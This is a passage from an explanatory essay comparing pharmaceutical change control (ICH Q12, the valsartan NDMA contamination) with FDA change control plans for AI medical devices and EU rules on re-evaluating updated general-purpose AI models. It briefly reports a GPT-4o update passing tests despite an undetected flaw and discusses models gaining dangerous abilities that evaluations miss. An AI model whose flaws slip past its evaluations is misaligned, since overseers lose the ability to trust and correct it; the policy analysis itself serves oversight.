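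The guideline also covers evidence that takes a long time to gather. Ideally, a company would confirm that a changed drug keeps for three years by storing it for three years. ICH lets the company rely on other evidence where it can justify this, such as tests under harsher conditions, statistical models and earlier data, and promise to complete the long-term study after the change. This is a sensible compromise for shelf life because the company can shorten the expiry date or recall the drug if the study finds a problem, although patients will already have taken some of it.

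### Where the flexibility ends

A change protocol cannot cover a change that requires new data on safety or efficacy, or on how the body absorbs and processes the drug. This rules out some new formulations, changes that create impurities needing safety studies, and changes that might provoke an immune response. Genzyme could not have used a protocol to move Myozyme to 2,000-litre batches once the FDA wanted clinical data.

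The EMA adds that a company must be able to define all the necessary tests and pass marks beforehand. It has found that this can be difficult for complex changes, such as completely redesigning how an active ingredient is made. It also discourages companies from submitting protocols for changes they have no concrete plans to make, for example when a company wants to add a factory but has not chosen one.

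Changes that are acceptable individually may also be unacceptable in combination. A company might switch to finer particles, a faster mixer and a larger batch, each within its agreed limits, after studying each change only on its own. If a protocol covers several changes, ICH expects the company to address their cumulative risk and explain how they are linked. Before making any planned change, the company should consider what else it is changing at the same time and whether the original category still fits. The EMA prefers a separate protocol for each change unless the changes are clearly related and the company will make them together.

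These rules work best for changes that a company plans together. A long series of small, separate changes is harder to handle, and Q12 sets no limit on how many can accumulate before the company must compare the current product with the original. It relies on the company to review its risks periodically and to notice trends in its regular quality reviews.

These arrangements depend on the company's quality system, because regulators give up advance review of some changes only when they trust the company to assess them properly. If inspectors find serious problems with how the company manages changes, the FDA may revise the established conditions, reporting categories and protocols it has already approved, until the system is working again. A critical failure at a supplier can have the same effect, and the company should tell regulators about it.

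The flexibility does not automatically extend to a new factory either. The company has to reassess the relevant conditions for that site, and the FDA considers whether the site should have the same flexibility. However, the FDA does not require a special inspection before a company starts using Q12. It relies mainly on routine inspections, so a company with a deteriorating quality system might keep its lighter reporting categories until the next inspection.

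### Adoption by 2026

Seven years after ICH adopted Q12, companies in the United States and Europe rarely use established conditions. For *Implementation of Established Conditions and Use of Quality by Design Principles* (2025), Nakayama, Yamauchi and colleagues surveyed members of Japan's drug makers' association and their foreign affiliates about new drug applications since November 2019. By spring 2024, the 60 companies that replied had proposed established conditions in 5 of 85 American applications, 3 of 107 European ones and 64 of 191 Japanese ones.

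The United States needed no new law, because the FDA's rule already required companies to report changes to conditions in an approved application. The agency published Q12 as guidance in May 2021, along with a draft guidance on how to apply it. The FDA still labels the second document a draft, and its *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which runs to 20 October 2026, lists no final version. Proposing established conditions is voluntary, and a company that proposes none follows the ordinary rule. Companies that do propose them seem to benefit. Pink Sheet's *How Firms Are Using ICH Q12 Guideline To Reduce US FDA Oversight* reported that most had won lighter oversight of future changes, and that Sandoz had cut the number of established conditions in one application by 19%.

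European law did not provide for established conditions when Nakayama and colleagues carried out their survey, so even three applications is surprising. The EU has since amended its regulation, effective 1 January 2025, and new guidelines on classifying changes followed on 15 January 2026. According to EMA's *New Variations Guidelines webinar for MAH (human)* (2026), the guidelines moved some changes into lighter categories and recognised the lifecycle document. For example, moving a biological test to another laboratory went from Type II to Type IB.

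The lifecycle document has little practical effect in Europe so far. Under EMA's *Questions and answers on the use of Product Lifecycle Management (PLCM) document* (2026), it is optional, and a company can add it only to an already approved drug, through a Type II variation. The company may list reporting categories in it, but the EU's own classification overrides them. The new guidelines include codes for changes made in line with the document, but the EMA has told companies not to use these codes until it issues further guidance. For now, a European company that wants a lighter category for a planned change still needs a change protocol. The EU expects to revise the system again after it finishes reforming its main medicines laws.

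Japan's higher figure is largely due to an older system. Since 2005, companies applying there have marked each part of the manufacturing description with a symbol showing whether a future change will need approval or only a notification. Established conditions fit easily into this system, and Japan has applied Q12 since 2021. But regulators set the categories when they approve the drug, often more strictly than in Europe or the United States, and Japan had no general guideline for classifying a change at the time a company planned it. In September 2024 the government issued a notification allowing a more flexible, risk-based approach. The detailed guidelines had not appeared when Nakayama and colleagues finished their paper in February 2025.

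Adoption elsewhere has been slower still. Deavin and colleagues looked at nine ICH countries outside the founding regions, including Brazil, China and South Korea. In 2023 all nine had some system of risk-based categories, compared with three of the six surveyed in 2020. None had introduced established conditions or the lifecycle document, and only Brazil used change protocols. China began a pilot shortly after the survey.

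Part of the delay is legal, because some countries must amend their legislation before a regulator can accept test results in a lighter category. But companies have also held back where the law already allows established conditions. They most often told Nakayama and colleagues that they left established conditions out of American and European applications because nobody required them. Some did not understand the idea well or saw no benefit, and others worried that an unfamiliar proposal would delay the approval of a new drug. Such a delay would cost the company sales immediately, while the flexibility helps only if the company later wants to change something.

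The benefit is also limited. As with the FDA's existing categories, a lighter category shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the testing. And if a company sells the drug in a hundred countries, only a few of their regulators will honour the agreement, so the slowest approvals will take as long as before.

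## Valsartan: a process change whose impurity went untested

The FDA's rule and ICH Q12 both depend on companies assessing their own changes competently. In November 2011 Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese manufacturer, approved a new process for making the active ingredient of the blood pressure drug valsartan. Between July 2012 and July 2018, patients took tablets containing N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen that formed during the new process.

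### A cheaper process

Huahai changed its manufacturing process to get a higher yield at a lower cost, according to *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), a warning letter FDA sent after inspecting the factory. FDA blacked out the name of the solvent in the new process, but *Rapid and efficient high-performance liquid chromatography analysis of N-nitrosodimethylamine impurity in valsartan* identifies it as dimethylformamide.

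The valsartan molecule contains a tetrazole, a ring of four nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom. Huahai built this ring with azide, a highly reactive substance that damages DNA, then destroyed the leftover azide with sodium nitrite, which turns into nitrous acid in acidic conditions. EMA's *Assessment report* (2019) explains how this step could produce NDMA, which also damages DNA. The solvent, dimethylformamide, can break down into dimethylamine at high temperatures, and may also contain some from the start. The nitrous acid converted this dimethylamine into NDMA.

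The older process also contaminated valsartan. The EDQM, the European body that sets quality standards for medicines, reported in *Update on detection of nitrosamines in valsartan and validated testing method* (2018) that valsartan made that way contained N-nitrosodiethylamine (NDEA), a close relative of NDMA.

### Who reviewed the change

Huahai classed the new process as critical under its own change system. But it did no formal risk assessment, according to the FDA inspection form quoted in Fierce Pharma's *FDA berates Chinese drugmaker tied to global valsartan recall*. It hired an outside firm to do a laboratory-scale study. According to the warning letter, Huahai also did not consider whether the solvent's breakdown products could form toxic impurities, or whether the new process needed new tests.

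The company described the change differently to the FDA, reporting it as minor in a December 2013 amendment to its drug master file (PharmaCompass, *Valsartan saga*, 2018). A drug master file is a confidential description of how a supplier makes an ingredient. Tablet makers can refer to it in their own applications, but the FDA does not approve it. When a supplier changes its process, it must notify the tablet makers, who then have to report the change under their own approvals.

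It is unclear whether any tablet maker filed the prior-approval supplement normally needed for a change in synthesis that may alter the impurities. The warning letter covers only Huahai's conduct, and the published summaries of the inspection form do not mention the tablet makers' filings. A tablet maker that accepted the word "minor" might have put the change in an annual report, but that is a guess. In her summary for Redica, Barbara Unger, a specialist in manufacturing rules, wondered whether FDA inspectors had ever followed up on the amendment. The agency cited Huahai for quality defects in November 2016 and May 2017, as Brennan reported in *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (2018), so inspectors had opportunities to follow up.

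In Europe, the EDQM had issued a certificate covering Huahai's valsartan. Such a certificate confirms that the European standard can control an ingredient's quality, and tablet makers can cite it instead of describing the process. The EDQM confirmed that the certified process changed in 2012, but its update did not give the change's category or describe any review.

### Why the purity tests missed NDMA

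The standard purity tests for valsartan checked for the drug's mirror-image form and two closely related molecules, according to *Understanding the molecular–pharmaceutical basis of sartan recalls focusing on valsartan*. Official standards also covered leftover water, but none of these tests would have identified NDMA.

A general limit on unnamed impurities would not have helped much. The EMA described one valsartan maker whose limit for any impurity it had not singled out was 0.10%, or 1,000 parts per million (ppm). Across 6,833 batches of Huahai's valsartan, NDMA averaged 60 ppm and peaked at 240 ppm. Even the peak would have been well within such a limit, but regulators later set the limit for NDMA in valsartan at 0.3 ppm.

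But NDMA had probably left a trace in another of the company's tests. Manufacturers check for leftover solvents with a chromatograph, which separates a mixture and plots each substance as a peak. In charts from the batches Huahai made in 2012 to validate the new process, the FDA found at least one unidentified peak where NDMA was likely to appear. Huahai told inspectors it had known of such a peak in its valsartan charts and had treated it as noise.

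On 6 June 2018 Huahai received a complaint from a customer about a similar unknown peak in a test for leftover solvents in its valsartan. The substance turned out to be NDMA. European authorities learned of it that month and began a formal review on 5 July. Companies recalled tablets around the world.

Huahai investigated and concluded that only one of its valsartan processes was affected. The FDA then found NDMA in several batches from another process, which did not use the suspect solvent. Huahai had not examined whether reused solvents or shared equipment could have carried the contamination from one process to the other. More than two months after the first discovery, Huahai told customers and regulators that it had also found NDEA in valsartan made between 2011 and 2015.

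### How much harm it did

Nobody knows how many patients took contaminated tablets or how much NDMA each patient swallowed, because finding out would require knowing which batches each of them used. The EMA instead estimated the risk for a patient with the worst plausible exposure.

The calculation starts from cancer rates in rats and assumes that risk rises in proportion to the total dose. On that basis, if 100,000 people took 96 billionths of a gram of NDMA every day for life, one of them would develop cancer as a result. A patient on the highest dose of valsartan, 320 mg a day, would have taken about 200 times that amount from an average Huahai batch. Over six years, roughly a twelfth of a 70-year life, the extra risk is about 17 in 100,000, or 1 in 5,800. EMA's *Update on review of valsartan medicines* (2018) gave a similar figure of about 1 in 5,000.

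The FDA initially estimated one additional cancer for every 8,000 people who took the highest dose for four years. Per year of exposure, that is almost the same as the European figure. Brennan reported in *FDA Clarifies Impurity Risks From ARB Recalls* (2019) that the FDA later said the vast majority of patients had received much smaller amounts.

The EMA's worst-case estimate rose to 29.5 additional cancers per 100,000 people when it included four years of exposure to the highest levels of NDEA. The agency called this risk very low compared with a lifetime cancer risk of about 50%. If a million people had been exposed to that extent, though, the estimate would imply 295 additional cancers, and no doctor could tell which cancers the tablets had caused.

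Direct evidence from patients is limited. Pottegård and colleagues (2018) followed 5,150 people in Denmark and found 9% more cancer among those who had taken possibly contaminated valsartan, though the true difference could have been anywhere from 15% less to 41% more. The average follow-up of 4.6 years was too short to rule out cancers that take decades to develop.

The EMA decided against screening exposed patients. Colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 40 of every 100,000 people, so screening with it might have hurt more patients than it helped. The agency also warned patients not to stop their medicine without talking to a doctor, because untreated high blood pressure was much more dangerous than the contamination.

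### What regulators changed

The EMA's committee required companies to review how they made valsartan and similar drugs, change any process that could form nitrosamines (the chemical family of NDMA and NDEA), and introduce controls to detect them. It set interim limits based on the cancer-risk calculation and planned to lower them to 0.03 ppm after two years. Its toxicology advisers had disagreed about whether to set a limit at all. Some accepted a very small risk, as regulators do for other carcinogens, while others wanted companies to avoid processes that could form nitrosamines altogether.

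The EDQM added NDMA and NDEA limits to the certificates for these drugs, whether or not a particular process was likely to produce these impurities, according to its website. In November 2020, before the stricter limit took effect, the EMA aligned the rules with those for other medicines and applied the limits to finished tablets instead of the active ingredient, according to its *Angiotensin-II-receptor antagonists (sartans) containing a tetrazole group*.

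By then regulators had also found nitrosamines in the diabetes drug pioglitazone and the heartburn drug ranitidine. The EMA asked companies to check every human medicine with a chemically made active ingredient, as Spinei described in *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities* (2019). Companies had six months to assess the risk on paper and three years to test the products that looked suspect. If they then needed to change a process or specification, they had to file the change with regulators.

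The FDA barred Huahai's products from the United States in September 2018, and FDA scientists developed three methods for detecting the impurities. The FDA also told the company to regularly compare its products' impurities with those in its original filing or in older batches. Such a comparison can reveal a new peak even if nobody predicted it. The agency had closed the warning letter by November 2021, according to GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021).

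### Wrong category, weak assessment or unknown hazard?

A stricter filing category might not have exposed the NDMA, although Huahai appears to have misclassified the change by calling it critical in its own files and minor in its filing. Huahai did no formal risk assessment even after labeling the change critical. The EDQM had certified Huahai's older process, which produced NDEA, and by the end of January 2019 it had suspended valsartan certificates from seven manufacturers while it reviewed the risk of nitrosamines. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that Gottlieb and Woodcock conceded that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how the impurities could form in this process. A full FDA review might still have helped if the reviewer had seen the 2012 charts and asked about the unexplained peak.

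Huahai's weak assessment is better documented. The company argued that predicting NDMA would have required "an extra dimension over current industry practice". The FDA replied that common practice does not always meet the legal standard and that Huahai was responsible for finding suitable tests. Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* pointed out that this reply conflicted with earlier statements by the agency's leaders.

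Huahai's defence has some force, because predicting NDMA would have required a chemist to connect the solvent, its breakdown product and the nitrite. But the company could have investigated an unknown peak without predicting NDMA. It then modified the process in July and August 2018 to solve the problem, and European inspectors found its risk assessment for that change unsatisfactory, as Brennan reported in *EMA/EDQM Find Major Deviations at China Manufacturer Embroiled in Valsartan Contamination* (2018).

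Chemists had long known that nitrite and certain amines form nitrosamines, and the EMA's report cites a 1967 paper on one such reaction. Yet regulators had not recognised nitrosamines as potential impurities in this class of drugs, according to the EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines*. Several other manufacturers made the same mistake, so a company that followed normal practice could have missed NDMA too. This probably explains why regulators responded mainly with new tests, limits and process reviews rather than stricter reporting categories.

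A change's category determines how much scrutiny it gets, but reviewers can still miss a problem if the submitted tests can't detect it. If a tablet maker had filed a prior-approval supplement containing only the standard purity results, an FDA reviewer could have spent months on them without learning about the NDMA. AI developers can have the same problem, as OpenAI did in April 2025, when a GPT-4o update passed its tests despite a flaw they didn't detect.

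## AI medical devices: updates authorised in advance

The FDA already applies change control to machine learning in medical devices. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and much of this software now uses AI to read scans or monitor patients. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports 335 authorisations in 2025, and about three-quarters of the total are in radiology.

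The maker of an AI device can often improve it by retraining it on new data. But the FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A significant change normally requires a new submission, so a company that retrained its model every few months would need one each time. With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the company can instead ask the FDA to authorise a set of changes in advance.

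The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans for AI in 2019. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows these plans for all kinds of device. A company does not need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The FDA's detailed advice for AI is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued on 18 August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance isn't binding, so a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

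A PCCP resembles a drug change protocol but can save the company more work. A drug company that uses a protocol usually still files the change with the regulator, but in a lighter category. A device maker whose update follows its PCCP records the update in its own quality system, changes the labelling if necessary and releases it.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the changes the company intends to make. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the company can test. The company must say how often it expects to update the device, and whether every hospital will get the same version or some will get one adapted to their own patients. It must also say whether a person will approve each update or the software will install it automatically. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, but suggests that companies limit how much these can change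 the device.

The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect new data and retrain the model, which tests and pass marks it will use for each change, how it will release the update, and what it will tell users. The company must keep the test data away from the people developing the model, because a model tuned to the test data will score better on the test than it performs in practice.

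In the impact assessment, the company sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests address those risks. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them.

The guidance also deals with gradual drift, which ICH Q12 leaves mostly to the company's periodic reviews. The company should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Otherwise, ten updates that each made the device slightly worse could all pass. Likewise, another company that wants to market a device by showing that it is equivalent to one already on sale must compare its device with the version that the FDA reviewed, not one that the maker has since changed under a plan.

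### Which updates fit

Suitable changes include retraining on more data from the same kind of patient, accepting scans from additional machines, and adding a limited new input such as the patient's age. The device must keep the same intended use. The FDA thinks it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would be safe for a new disease or group of patients. The guidance uses hypothetical devices to show which changes would and would not qualify.

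| Device | Update the plan covers | Update that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms without missing many more emergencies | Claiming that the monitor can predict instability before it begins |
| Software that helps doctors assess skin lesions | Running on more smartphones, if their cameras meet the plan's specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
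| Software that flags X-rays showing a possibly misplaced feeding tube | Retraining to catch more misplaced tubes | Also looking for air around the lung |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder, tested as agreed | The same retraining, tested against a different standard of correctness |

In the ventilator example, the plan allows the company's change, but the company cannot carry out the agreed test, so the plan no longer covers the change. In the hospital monitor example, the company retrains the model to detect more emergencies. The retrained model detects no more than before, but it can now predict them. The company needs a new submission to advertise this ability because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

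### A plan in use: Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that examines CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors find the disease hard to distinguish from other lung diseases and sometimes need a surgical biopsy, which can be dangerous. The software classifies a scan as either suggestive of the disease or inconclusive, and specialists consider that result along with other evidence.

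The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024 and cleared a version with a change plan in a letter dated 7 November 2025 (FDA, 2025). The maker, Imvaria, then used the plan to develop version 2. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Imvaria's chief executive, describes this version. The paper says the plan was part of the 2024 authorisation, but the FDA's file presents it as a later addition.

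The plan's description of modifications allows three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as age, sex and lung-function results. Version 2 combines a new architecture with extra inputs. Imvaria kept the original model and added a second one that uses the scan along with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air the patient can forcefully breathe out). If any of these three patient details is missing, the software uses version 1.

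Under the modification protocol, Imvaria had to test the new version on patients whose data it had not used for training. It trained the added model on the same group of more than 2,000 patients it had used for version 1, and had the extra facts for 63% of the training cases. It then tested both versions on 300 other patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

To pass, Imvaria had to show that the software flagged more than 30% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and left unflagged more than 80% of patients without it (its specificity). It also had to show that neither figure was more than 10 percentage points lower than in version 1.

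Version 2 passed. It flagged 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217, compared with 29. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The paper calls the improvement modest, and it may be due to chance. With only 83 patients, a version would have to flag about 33 of them to show, at the usual level of statistical confidence, that its true sensitivity was above 30%. This made the 30% mark stricter in practice than the 10-point margin, which sounds generous for software that finds fewer than half of all cases, would suggest.

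The brief public summary of the impact assessment lists better performance as the benefit of each kind of change and worse performance as the risk. Imvaria addresses the risk by checking the model on test data and testing the code. The summary does not discuss how the changes might interact.

If version 2 had failed, Imvaria would have had to record the failure and keep version 1. The FDA allows a company to repeat a test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Imvaria could still have submitted version 2 for ordinary review. If Imvaria had released a significant change outside the plan without a new submission, the device would have been legally adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize such devices.

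The test was weaker than the procedure around it. The 300 patients were the same ones Imvaria had used to get version 1 authorised, and their data dated from 2005 to 2018. The FDA warned in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* that the results might not apply to modern scanners, and it required a further study with newer images. It also disagreed with how Imvaria had defined success. The company had compared the software's sensitivity with that of doctors applying strict criteria, but its specificity with a fixed mark of 80%, and both comparisons favoured the software. The FDA authorised the device anyway because it saw a small probable benefit.

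Under the plan, Imvaria will nevertheless assess updates by the same statistical standards as in the original authorisation, so weaknesses in the original evidence can carry over to every later version. Repeatedly testing on the same patients is also a problem, because the company gradually learns which designs do well on them. The guidance includes a question about how companies will prevent this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not an independent validation.

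### Few devices have plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had plans. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. Most devices have no plan on either count, but the two counts are hard to reconcile. If both were right, only 15 devices would have received plans in 2023 and 2025 combined, although the FDA authorised hundreds of AI devices in each of those years. The researchers may have defined AI devices differently or searched different documents.

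The FDA's public documents often omit parts of the plans that do exist. Dabek and colleagues checked whether these documents covered the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users. They found all four for 72% of the plans. For one plan in ten, they could not find even the list of changes, so a doctor using that device could not look up which parts of it might change.

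Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a missed opportunity and concluded that unidentified barriers remain. One likely barrier is that a company must know in advance what it will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a 2026 paper on European law, notes that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate their changes when they apply. Other companies may not want to update their devices often enough to justify the work. Because so few plans are in use, there is little evidence about how well updates made under them perform in hospitals.

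### Devices built on generative models

Unlike Fibresolve, which gives one of two answers, a generative model, such as the one behind a chatbot, composes its own text. In slides from November 2024, the FDA said that a device that uses a generative model may need De Novo review, the route for types of device with no close equivalent on the market. The agency could then set special requirements for that type, such as a plan for monitoring performance after release.

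Section 515C also applies to generative devices, but plans for them are harder to write because the FDA prefers specific, testable changes. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 paper, stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. If a company's device relied on another firm's language model and the supplier withdrew it, the company would probably need a new submission to switch to the next model, unless its plan had described the switch and how to test it.

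### Two European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many AI medical devices as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Broadly, this means a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the technical documentation do not require a new assessment.

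This resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. A provider might list particular changes with tests and pass marks, or write something much vaguer and hope the assessor accepts it. The Act's concept of substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law, which applies to the same products, so an update exempt under one law could still need review under the other.

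The cost of repeated assessments often leads companies to sell devices with models that never change, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform, still a proposal in November 2026, would add change control plans to the device law as well.

The other European rule is Annex 22, a draft addition to the EU's rules on drug manufacturing. It covers AI that drug companies use in their factories, for instance to inspect vials, and it restricts the type of model instead of authorising changes in advance. According to an industry blog's summary, *Annex 22* (2025), the draft covers only static, deterministic models. A static model does not learn while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. A chatbot with fixed weights could still fail the second condition, because many chatbots vary their answers to the same question.

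These limits apply to critical tasks, meaning those that could affect patient safety or drug quality. The draft allows language models in less critical work, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. Many respondents to the public consultation asked regulators to go further and consider the risk of each use instead of banning any technology outright, as GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reported.

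The consultation closed on 7 October 2025, and EMA's inspectors aimed to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, according to Scilife, a software company. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still treated the annex as a draft on 19 October 2026.

Annex 22 is the more cautious of the two rules and probably the easier to enforce, since an inspector can check more easily whether a model learns in use than whether a particular update was safe. But a static model can become less accurate as equipment and materials change, and then need replacing. The company would still need a way to decide how much testing the replacement requires.

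### What carries over to general-purpose models

Several features of the FDA's plans would suit any AI developer, medical or not. A developer can set its pass marks before it trains a new version, compare that version with both the original and the latest release, and keep a record of versions that fail. Most of this would cost little compared with training the model.

The concept of intended use is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. The FDA can say that looking for air around the lung is a new use because the company designed the software to find misplaced feeding tubes. A general-purpose chatbot isn't designed for one specific use, and its users may already be showing it X-rays, whether or not the developer tested it on them. The developer therefore can't rely on a new use to tell when the old evaluation record no longer applies.

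Agreeing on the right answer is also harder. Imvaria knew which of its 300 patients had the disease because specialists had reviewed each case and had surgical tissue for 95% of them. Developers can check a model's mathematics or computer code about as reliably. They have no comparably reliable way to judge whether a chatbot gave good advice to someone in distress, and a pass mark means little if the people scoring the answers disagree.

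The FDA's plans are also designed mainly to catch updates that make a device worse at its job. A general-purpose model can become more dangerous by getting better, for example at finding weaknesses in other people's software. A developer would therefore need upper limits on some abilities as well as lower limits on others, and would have to look for abilities it never meant to add. The maker of the hospital monitor happened to notice that its model could predict emergencies, and nobody needed to use that ability until the company had tested it. Chatbot users, however, could find and use a new ability before the developer knew about it.

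A single plan for everything a chatbot does would be too vague to meet the FDA's standard. Narrower plans look more feasible. A company that uses a language model only to answer questions about train tickets could define that task, collect questions with known answers and agree in advance which updates it may make. The developer of the underlying model could write a similar plan for one danger, such as help with making biological weapons, and set a limit that no update may exceed without a full new evaluation. The developer would still have to evaluate the model's other behaviour separately.

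## What AI laws and company policies count as a change

The EU and some American states now put duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, and several developers have written their own safety policies. These laws and policies include rules on when a changed model needs fresh tests or a new report. Unlike Fibresolve, a general-purpose chatbot has no authorised plan listing the updates its developer may make. Most of the rules instead depend on a word such as "material" or "significant", and the developer usually decides whether its own update qualifies.

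### When a Model Report needs updating

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. A company can help show that it complies by following a voluntary code, whose safety rules are in Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, as the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explained.

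A company that follows the code gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report contains the test results, describes the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Versions that are fine-tuned or have different tools or safeguards can all count as the same model. An update therefore usually falls under the existing report, and the company has to work out whether that report is still valid.

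Under Measure 7.6 of the code, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risk. One example is a material change in what the model can do, tends to do or has access to, which could result from further training, extra tools or more computing effort per answer. Another is a material change in how people use the model or in the products that contain it. When writing the report, the company must list conditions that would overturn its reasoning, and it must update the report if one of them occurs.

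Some grounds can arise even when the model has not changed. A serious incident or near miss, including one involving another company's similar model, may show that the company misjudged the risk. Researchers may also develop much better tests, or discover that the old ones did not reflect real use. Other valsartan makers were in this position in 2018, when the discovery of NDMA in Huahai's product cast doubt on the safety evidence for theirs.

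If the company deliberately makes a material change, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model. After an incident, it only has to update the report within a reasonable time. The difference makes sense because a company can delay a release until it has the assessment results, but it can't control when an incident happens.

In the full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies, so adding a new tool does not necessarily require repeating every test. But the code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days (about four weeks) for most risks and methods. A company that made a material change every week would have several assessments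 running at once.

The company must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of its final sign-off, but it does not need the office's approval to release the model. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately sends an interim version with its main reasoning. Users could therefore have the changed model for weeks before the office sees the complete test results. In this respect, even the code's strictest route is less strict than a prior-approval supplement.

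Each update must include a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the report changed. A later reader can then see which tests apply to which version.

For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. A chatbot that its developer retrains every few weeks will rarely meet the first condition.

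The report must also describe, in general terms, how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ. This gives the AI Office some advance notice, much as a change protocol does for a drug regulator. But the company does not have to commit to tests and pass marks for each planned change, and it does not get lighter treatment for changes it describes in advance.

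### Lighter tests between full assessments

A company can't know whether an update is material without testing it. Measure 1.2 of the code therefore requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies in its safety framework. It might test every month, after a set amount of further training, or before it gives the model to more users. Letting the model use more computation per answer or a new tool can also be a trigger point.

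These lighter tests can be fully automatic and need not meet the code's standards for a full evaluation. If the results look worrying, the company must test more broadly or deeply, or carry out the full assessment. For example, a developer might test its model on a short set of biology questions after each month of further training. It might take no action on small variations in the score, but it would bring in specialists if the score rose suddenly.

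As with valsartan's purity tests, the weakness is that a test can miss a danger it was not designed to detect. A short set of biology questions will not show that a model has become better at breaking into computers, so the company may never start the assessment that would have found this. The code reduces this risk by also requiring companies to monitor models after release and take account of incidents.

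### Comparison with a safe reference model

A company can also avoid some of the work by showing that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted, called a safe reference model. Appendix 2 of the code sets three conditions for a reference model:

- It has been through the full assessment, the company found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. Alternatively, it was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025.
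- The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the company's own models. Another developer's model can also serve if the company has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the weights.
- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The exemption for older models is convenient but weakly justified. Most of these models were less capable than their successors, which is somewhat reassuring, but a model can qualify because of its release date even if no one has assessed it to the code's standard.

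If a developer makes a smaller, cheaper version of a fully assessed model, it compares the two separately for each systemic risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks (standard tests) must all be no higher than the assessed model's, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. If its information is uncertain, it must leave a wider safety margin.

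Imvaria had to show that its update was not much worse than the original, while an AI developer has to show that its new model is not much better at, for example, planning a cyberattack. Low scores alone would be poor evidence of safety, because a less skilled model with a broken filter could still do more harm than a skilled one with a working filter. The condition on design, behaviour and safeguards covers that case, but only if the developer knows that the models differ in this way.

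A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluators for the risk in question. If it qualifies for every risk, it is also exempt from the six-month update. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included a section on similarly safe models in a template safety policy that any company may copy.

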